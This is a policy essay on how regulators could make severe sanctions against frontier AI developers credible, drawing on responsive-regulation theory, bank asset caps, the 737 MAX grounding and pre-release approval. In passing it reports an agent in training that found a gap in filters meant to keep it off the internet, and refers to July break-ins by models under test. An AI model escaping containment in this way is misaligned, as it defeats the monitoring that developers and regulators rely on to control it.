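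Having few companies makes the lesson easier to spread. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that industry gossip would carry news of an exemplary punishment even through a loosely connected industry, and the leading AI developers watch one another closely. But it is hard to work out what the lesson is. If the regulator suspends a small developer, the leading ones learn little about their own risk, because the public could do without the small one. If it suspends a leading one, the others may attribute the suspension to that company's quarrels with the government. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the research, warns that inconsistent enforcement may undermine what companies know about the rules. With five companies and perhaps one severe case every few years, a single inconsistent decision would have a large effect.

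### What have researchers found?

Researchers have seldom tested the theory as a whole. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked businesses how one enforcement agency had reacted to them over the course of an investigation. They found little evidence that the agency practised tit-for-tat. Where it did, they found slight evidence that companies behaved better and none that their attitudes improved. These results give the theory only weak support, partly because regulators seem to escalate and forgive much less systematically than it recommends.

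There is more research on whether punishing companies deters them. For *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found 265 eligible quantitative studies. Punishment tended to go with less offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant, and less rigorous studies were more likely to find that enforcement worked. A summary of the same title on CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, reports that ten studies taken together showed no significant effect of punitive sanctions on offending by companies.

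Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies in *What Works?*. Laws alone and punishment alone had no significant effect on companies. Inspections and other regulatory policies had a significant effect, but not consistently. Only combinations of several methods consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. Simpson and van Rooij (2026) still cite this review in *The Criminology of Regulation* for research on the deterrence of corporate crime, and Braithwaite lists it on his website as evidence that responsive regulation works.

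The review fits Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to use many tools, but it does not show that the tools need a severe sanction above them. It compares mixtures of methods with single methods, so a successful mixture of inspections, advice and modest fines would support their advice even if no company feared closure. The findings on punishment are also a poor guide to suspensions. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders usually face a low risk of detection and mild punishment, so the studies mostly measure sanctions that a company could ignore. And because regulators punish the companies that offend most, a study that compares companies at a single moment can make effective punishment look useless.

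Publicly owned utilities and hospitals offer a more direct comparison, because regulators can hardly close a city's only waterworks. Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared public agencies with private firms that provide similar services under the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. Public agencies were more likely to break the rules, and regulators were less likely to punish them severely when they did. This is what one would expect if doubt about the largest penalty made smaller ones less effective. But public agencies may also break the rules more often because voters resist the higher charges needed to fund repairs, and because managers do not lose profits when their agency pays a fine. The comparison therefore supports the theory but does not show how much of the difference comes from the lack of a credible threat of closure.

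### Would developers cooperate anyway?

Some of the evidence against the theory comes from Ayres and Braithwaite, who devised it. They report that nursing home inspectors in places that never prosecute still persuade profit-making homes to do expensive things. When asked why, the managers say that the law requires it or that they agree with the inspector about what is best for the residents. Evidently a company can comply without any credible threat.

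Threats can even discourage compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite cite more than 50 studies of how rewards and other outside pressure affect motivation. People who feel controlled by such pressure are often less willing to make the effort once it stops. Baldwin and Black (2008) similarly object in *Really Responsive Regulation* that the constant threat of harsh sanctions at the top of the enforcement pyramid can make voluntary compliance at the bottom impossible. If so, companies might cooperate better with a regulator whose worst threat they did not take seriously.

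Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the threat but stop mentioning it. They imagine a boss who gives an employee $50 to buy flowers for a sick colleague. The employee feels trusted, although both know the boss could punish theft. If the boss adds that anyone who keeps the change will lose their job, the trust is gone. Leaving the threat unspoken is a sensible way to treat honest companies, but it works on dishonest ones only if the power to punish them is real.

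The nursing homes are also an easier test than AI development. A home that spends more on its residents does not usually lose business to a nearby home, but a developer that delays a model for a month of tests may lose customers to a competitor that skipped them. Baldwin and Black point out that competition and industry culture often influence companies much more than regulators do.

Persuasion will also work better for some rules than for others. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, argues that tit-for-tat works best when the law matches the moral views of the people it governs. Anthropic has itself proposed mandatory outside tests, so a regulator might need little force to make it comply with a rule requiring them. But it disagreed with the June directive and obeyed it under threat of penalties.

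In an emergency, a regulator may have no time to find out whether persuasion would work. Baldwin and Black note that when the risk is catastrophic, climbing the pyramid step by step may not be feasible and the regulator may have to start near the top. If a model is helping someone build a biological weapon, the regulator needs it switched off that day. Even a fine that can be collected is of little use then, because a court may take two years to confirm it.

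## What would make severe sanctions more believable?

Most proposals for making severe sanctions believable try to reduce the harm to third parties (T), the political damage (P) or the legal risk (L) of imposing them. These are the terms on the right of the condition for punishing, H + D > T + P + L. A few proposals would instead take the decision away from officials who would rather not punish. Requiring approval before release is a third approach, which lets a regulator keep a model off the market by not approving it.

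### Capping a bank's growth

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, from growing. Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts and credit cards that customers had not asked for, and there had been abuses in its car-loan and mortgage businesses. The order capped the bank's total assets at their end-of-2017 level, about $1.95 trillion, until it improved its governance and controls, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* The bank could continue every kind of business as long as it stayed under the cap.

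Neither Wells Fargo nor the Federal Reserve expected the asset cap to last long. The bank's executives spoke of meeting the conditions by the end of 2018, but the Fed rejected its first plan. The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it, once outside reviewers and its own staff had assessed the bank's improvements (Federal Reserve, 2025).

By August 2020 the cap on Wells Fargo's assets had cost the bank roughly $4 billion in lost profits, according to a Bloomberg estimate in InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020). The estimate, which assumes the bank would otherwise have grown as fast and as profitably as its competitors, exceeds the $3 billion it paid that year to settle with prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Senior people in the industry told Bloomberg they saw the cap as regulators' harshest weapon short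 of closing a bank. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* found that the assets of its large competitors grew by 18.5 to 141.8 per cent while the cap was in force.

Wells Fargo's asset cap cost about $4 million a day in its first two and a half years. That is little for a bank that size, so the Fed could leave the cap in place for some 2,700 days. At a constant rate the total would have been about $11.5 billion, but the cost varied. More than five years in, the chief executive said the cap was "not a material limitation" at that moment, as Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually* reported.

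The cap did some harm to customers during the pandemic, when the bank turned away some deposits and struggled to meet companies' demand for loans. The Fed then stopped counting loans made under two emergency programmes for businesses towards the cap, according to Dodd Frank Update. It could reduce the harm without ending the penalty, whereas President Trump responded to the damage from the ban on ZTE by pressing to lift the ban entirely.

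The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) used the same tool in October 2024 in the TD Bank case, in which prosecutors had charged conspiracy and the bank kept its charter. The OCC (2024) capped TD's American bank at its existing size, about $434 billion. If the bank misses deadlines for fixing its controls, the OCC may order it to shrink by up to 7 per cent, or about $30 billion, and by up to another 7 per cent for each further year of delay. The penalty therefore grows if the company stalls, which Ayres and Braithwaite thought necessary to make holding out unattractive. TD Bank Group (2024) said it could serve its American customers "without interruption", although Banking Dive expected the cap to stall a plan for 150 new branches.

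Regulators have imposed painful asset caps on two very large banks, Wells Fargo and TD, and kept Wells Fargo under its cap for years. It is less clear whether caps deter other banks. The Justice Department says TD's failures to control money laundering lasted from 2014 to 2023, so they continued for more than five years after the Fed capped Wells Fargo. TD's managers may have thought of a cap as a penalty for cheating customers, not for failures like theirs.

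### Restricting part of an AI developer's work

A regulator could restrict an AI developer in a similar way, by suspending one model, limiting the computing power the developer uses for training, or stopping its staff from using its newest models. Customers would keep most of the products they already rely on.

A large penalty would be much easier to believe if the sanction were narrower and cost the public less. In the earlier example, each dollar the company lost cost the public two, and there was only a 10 per cent chance that officials would impose a $9 billion loss. If a narrower sanction cost the public 20 cents for each dollar the company lost, the chance would be 91 per cent, and the expected punishment would rise from $0.9 billion to about $8.2 billion.

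Officials have kept a single product off the market for a long time even when its maker was vital to the state. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months after its second crash, in March 2019, while Boeing's other airliners kept flying. The agency was protecting passengers, not punishing Boeing, and the danger was plain because the two crashes had killed 346 people. Officials would find it harder to keep an AI model off the market that long over a danger that had not yet killed anyone.

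A limit on training is harder to define than a limit on assets, which banks report under settled accounting rules. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that any measure of training compute has to answer: whether it includes the computing power used to generate artificial training data, whether it counts a failed run twice if the developer restarts it, and how it treats a model that keeps learning after its release. Companies could exploit the answers to stay just below the limit, so regulators would have to audit their training. A limit on training would also miss improvements that come from giving a model more computing time for each question.

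Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the developer as a whole, using a test such as its annual spending on AI research to decide which companies a law should cover. The same measure would probably suit a penalty too, since a cap on all research spending is harder to dodge than a cap on individual training runs and more like the caps imposed on banks.

Stopping internal use would address the danger directly when it lies inside the laboratory, as it did in the July break-ins. But it would be harder to verify than a ban on sales, which anyone can check. The regulator would need its own inspectors inside the company to see whether engineers were still using the model.

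### What did OpenAI's pauses cost?

OpenAI's pauses give some idea of how much a halt to training disrupts a developer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work for customers continued.

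The second halt was broader. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

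OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that customers would not pay for this. In November, OpenAI also acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in *People must remain in control of the future*.

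OpenAI's revenue still grew by nearly 50 per cent in the third quarter, which included the August pause, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). It then stayed at about $50 billion a year through October and November, nearly 20 per cent below the company's plan. People familiar with the matter attributed much of the shortfall to the lukewarm reception of GPT-6.2, released in November. There is no evidence that the pauses made that model worse, but the shortfall shows how much a developer's growth depends on its next model, and therefore how much a long halt to training could cost it later.

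Suppose a developer spends $30 billion a year on computing, half of it on research. Stopping all research for 25 days, the combined length of OpenAI's two pauses, would leave about $1 billion of computing idle, less whatever the company could switch to serving customers. If a developer earns $100 million a day, stopping all sales for the same period would cost it $2.5 billion in revenue, and its customers would lose the service.

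OpenAI chose when its pauses began, what they covered and when they ended, so those pauses are a poor guide to a halt that a company resists. They were also short, whereas the first two orders under the FRONTIER Act could last 135 days, about four and a half months. If Chinese developers are still about seven months behind, as jhallard estimated in early 2026, a training halt of that length could use up nearly two-thirds of the halted company's lead. The country would lose less if its other developers kept going, as they did in August, when, as *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary.

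Halting training does little immediate harm to customers but adds to the fear of helping a rival country. During the September pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). An administration with that view might find it easier to suspend a product, as this one did in June, than to stop a training run.

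### Keeping the service running

A regulator can also keep the broad sanction and prepare for its effects. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments required the largest banks to write resolution plans, which identify essential services, such as payments, and explain how to keep them running while shareholders and some lenders bear the losses. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators in the leading economies, evaluated these reforms in 2021. It concluded that large banks had become sturdier and easier to wind up, and that investors seemed to count less on a rescue, but that obstacles to winding up a large bank remained.

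Swiss officials had such a plan ready for Credit Suisse when its customers withdrew their money in March 2023, but they didn't use it. Instead, over a weekend, the government arranged for UBS, a competing bank, to buy Credit Suisse for about 3 billion Swiss francs, used emergency powers to avoid a shareholder vote, and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said afterwards that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

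A plan therefore does not bind the officials who have it. They will compare it with the other options available at the time, like the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. The Credit Suisse case is less discouraging for sanctions than for rescues, though. The Swiss had to act during a panic, before markets opened on Monday. A regulator punishing a healthy company can often choose the date and calm the markets first, as prosecutors did with the guilty pleas of 2014.

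The sale also left Switzerland with one very large international bank instead of two. If a government sold a disgraced AI developer to a competitor, the government would depend even more on the buyer, and its next threat would be harder to believe.

A plan for an AI developer's suspension might name a cloud company to run the existing models under licence in the meantime. The military's copies of Claude could run without Anthropic's control, which suggests that this is technically possible. But a model on public sale needs upkeep, such as new filters when people find new jailbreaks, and the people best able to build those filters work for the developer.

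Advance notice of a sanction gives customers time to switch providers, as it did for BNP Paribas's clients and the Pentagon. This works for penalties for past conduct, but in an emergency it would leave a dangerous model in use for months.

The threat of suspension would be more believable if customers had second suppliers they had already tested, because a suspension would then do less harm. Suppose standby contracts for every critical user cost $200 million a year and cut the harm a suspension does to others from $10 billion to $4 billion. If a suspension happened once in ten years, $2 billion of spending would avoid $6 billion of harm, and the contracts would also protect hospitals against ordinary outages. The contracts would not help if the regulator also suspended the standby developer for breaking the same rule.

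### Making owners and managers pay

In 1981 John Coffee, an American law professor, proposed fining companies in shares instead of cash. He saw that a cash fine large enough to deter a crime that is hard to detect may be more than the company can pay, and would hurt workers and customers. Under his plan the company would issue new shares to a state fund for victims of crime. It would lose no cash, so it could keep its staff and services, but every existing owner would hold a smaller part of it.

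If a company has *N* shares and the fund is to own a fraction *f* of it, the company must issue

*N* × *f* / (1 − *f*)

new shares. A company with a billion shares would issue about 52.6 million to give the fund 5 per cent. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's share sale, that stake would be worth $75 billion, about 30 times the largest fine the company could face under the AI Act. Paying $75 billion in cash would take nearly everything the sale raised. A founder with 2 per cent of the company would personally lose about $1.5 billion.

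If a sanction fell on a strategically important developer's investors and left its services running, most of the usual reasons for sparing the developer would not apply, because the army and the hospitals would be unaffected. The investors, including ordinary savers, would still complain, even though they would lose far more from a long suspension.

If a government-owned fund kept the shares a developer paid as a fine, the government would have a financial reason to spare that developer next time, so a law might require the fund to sell the shares within a few years. Fines paid in shares would also need new legislation, and because governments have hardly tried them, nobody knows how courts or markets would respond.

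A court could also replace a company's managers with an administrator who keeps the service going. When Bulb, a British energy supplier with about 1.7 million customers, failed in November 2021, a court put it into special administration. The government lent money, and customers kept their gas and electricity until a competitor took over the business about a year later. Bulb had failed financially and was not being punished, but its case shows that an essential service can continue without its former managers. This might be harder at a frontier developer, which depends on a few hundred researchers who could resign as soon as an administrator took over, whereas an energy supplier mostly buys and resells energy.

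Penalties on individuals do the least harm to everyone else. Regulators banned Wells Fargo's former chief executive, John Stumpf, from the banking industry (McGraw Hill, *After the Scandal*, 2025), and the Fed required the bank to replace three board members (ICBA, *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo*, 2025). No customer lost an account as a result. The OCC forbade TD to rehire staff who had taken part in the misconduct there and kept the right to act against individuals.

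In a case like the July break-ins, it would be hard to penalize individuals because a regulator would struggle to prove what a particular person knew. Since 2016, Britain has reduced this problem in banking by making named senior managers responsible for particular parts of the business. A regulator can penalize a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. An AI law could make one executive responsible for containing models under test. Managers who fear personal penalties may put less in writing, however, which would leave the regulator with less evidence.

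### Penalties that start automatically

If officials cannot be trusted to impose severe sanctions, a law could make the sanctions automatic. But if the penalty is too harsh, officials will avoid triggering it, as prosecutors did with the charter-termination rule for banks.

A severe sanction works better when a measured fact triggers it and nobody has to bring a charge. Under a 1991 law, American regulators must generally put a bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days of its capital falling to 2 per cent of its assets. Regulators have closed many banks under this rule. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2011 that the rule had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund in the financial crisis. Capital tends to fall after most of the damage has happened.

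When OpenAI's monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert about a model, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. Before the July break-ins, doubt did not lead to a halt. A law could apply a similar automatic rule to larger matters, for example by putting a developer's next release on hold whenever a required safety report is overdue. The penalty would be modest and the company could end it in a day by filing the report, so officials would have little reason to block it.

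Fixed thresholds also invite evasion. *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes banks that keep their assets just below a threshold or restructure to avoid it, and firms that lobby to move it. When American regulators replaced a single $50 billion threshold with several higher ones in 2019, fewer banks bunched just under $50 billion, and some began to bunch under $100 billion and $250 billion. A rule triggered by an overdue report is harder to game than one triggered by a quantity of computing power, but a company can still file an empty report on time.

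### Independent and competing enforcers

Severe sanctions are more believable when independent officials decide on them, because those officials feel less of the harm a sanction does, even though the harm itself is no smaller. On Janet Yellen's last working day as chair, the Federal Reserve, which sets its own budget, capped Wells Fargo's assets without waiting for prosecutors. An AI agency could also have leaders with long terms, and funding that Congress does not vote on each year. American presidents have been testing how strong such protections are, and in 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several commissions that Congress had designed to be independent.

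Several enforcers are harder to silence than one. If *n* regulators decide independently and each has a chance *p* of acting, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If three regulators each had an independent 10 per cent chance of imposing a severe sanction, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 27 per cent. Real regulators are not fully independent, and if all three answered to the same president, the chance would be closer to 10 per cent.

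Regulators can embarrass one another into acting. New York's banking regulator pushed federal officials to act faster on HSBC. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, most of Europe followed the next day, and the United States did so on 13 March. If the EU or California punished a developer over a dangerous model, the US federal government would have to explain why it had not.

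However, having several regulators makes settlements harder to reach. A company will pay one regulator less for a deal that leaves two others free to sue, and InvestmentNews notes that banks with a lot of money at stake prefer a single settlement with everyone. Inconsistent rules would also make it harder for a developer to know how to comply.

Developers have proposed reducing the number of enforcers. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would replace the states' frontier safety laws with a national framework. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that Congress could override the state laws quickly, while the federal standards and testing methods would take years to develop, leaving little enforcement in the meantime.

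### Approval before release

Under every rule considered so far, a developer may sell its model until somebody stops it, but an approval system keeps the model off the market until the developer persuades a regulator that it is safe enough. The regulator does not have to find a violation, win a case or take a product away from anyone.

Delaying approval of an unreleased model also does little harm to third parties, and it reduces what a company gains by hiding information. In an earlier example, handing over its test records raised a developer's expected fine by $0.6 billion, so it had a reason to withhold them. If the regulator will not approve a new model without the records, and the model would earn $20 million a day, withholding them for a month costs the developer as much as it saves, and withholding them for longer costs it more.

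Whether a release goes ahead by default depends on the details of the rule. OpenAI's blueprint requires the government to evaluate models before release, but the evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Khan points out that such a rule binds developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff to keep up. Amodei's proposal, by contrast, includes a power to block releases. In August, companies still did not know how long the administration's own reviews would take or what risk would count as sufficient, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

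Approval before release would not have prevented the July break-ins, because the models were still being tested. A regulator would need to approve training too. OpenAI has moved towards this in principle. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would amount to approval only if someone outside the company could reject the documents.

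### Does the pressure move to the approval decision?

Political pressure would move to the approval process. A developer waiting for approval would tell officials that each week of delay helped China, its investors would lobby Congress, and the Pentagon might want the new model before the regulator was ready to approve it.

But under an approval system, giving in would require somebody to sign the approval for an unsafe model, and that person will take the blame if the model causes a disaster. By contrast, officials can spare a company that has broken a rule by doing nothing, and afterwards it may be hard to say who decided. Officials who fear being blamed for an approval may instead become too cautious and hold up safe and useful models.

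A deadline weakens this protection, and evidence from drug approvals suggests how. The Food and Drug Administration has reviewed drugs to deadlines since a 1992 law. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The agency disputed their analysis. If the analysis was right, reviewers under time pressure approved drugs they would otherwise have examined for longer, even though the law let them refuse.

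An approval is also only as good as the information behind it, as American regulators learned after certifying the 737 MAX.

Approval helps much less once a model is in use. If a developer breaks a rule with a model that hospitals have relied on for a year, the regulator must again decide whether to withdraw it. But it could refuse to consider the company's next model until the company had fixed the problem. The OCC imposed this kind of restriction on TD, which needs the regulator's agreement to open a branch or enter a new market and, until its procedures improve, to add any new product. For a frontier developer that depends on regular releases, this might be the most believable severe sanction available. It would still need a statute allowing the regulator to hold back a safe model because of a breach involving another one, and the country would go without that model in the meantime.

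The table shows how each remedy bears on the four reasons a company may doubt a severe sanction. The entries are judgements, and most assume that a legislature has passed the necessary law.

| Remedy | Harm to third parties | The state needs the company | Weak legal basis | Fear of helping a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one model | Lower, especially if the model is new | Lower if older models stay available | Little change | Slightly lower |
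| Halt training or internal use | Very low at first | Low at first | New disputes over what counts as training | Higher |
| Resolution plans and second suppliers | Lower, if officials use the plan | Lower for services with a tested standby | Little change | Lower if the standby is domestic |
| Fines in shares | Falls on investors | Very low, unless the state keeps the shares | Untested | Low |
| Court-appointed administrator | Lower while staff stay | Lower while staff stay | Disputes over control of the company | Higher if researchers leave |
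| Personal liability | Very low | Low | Proof is difficult | Low |
| Automatic penalties | Unchanged | Unchanged, and officials may avoid the trigger | Lower if the trigger is a simple fact | Unchanged |
| Independent or several enforcers | Unchanged, but matters less to the enforcer | Matters less to the enforcer | More courts and more untested powers | Matters less to the enforcer |
| Approval before release | Very low for new models, unchanged for old ones | Lower, though the state may want the new model | The company has to make the case | Remains, as pressure to approve |
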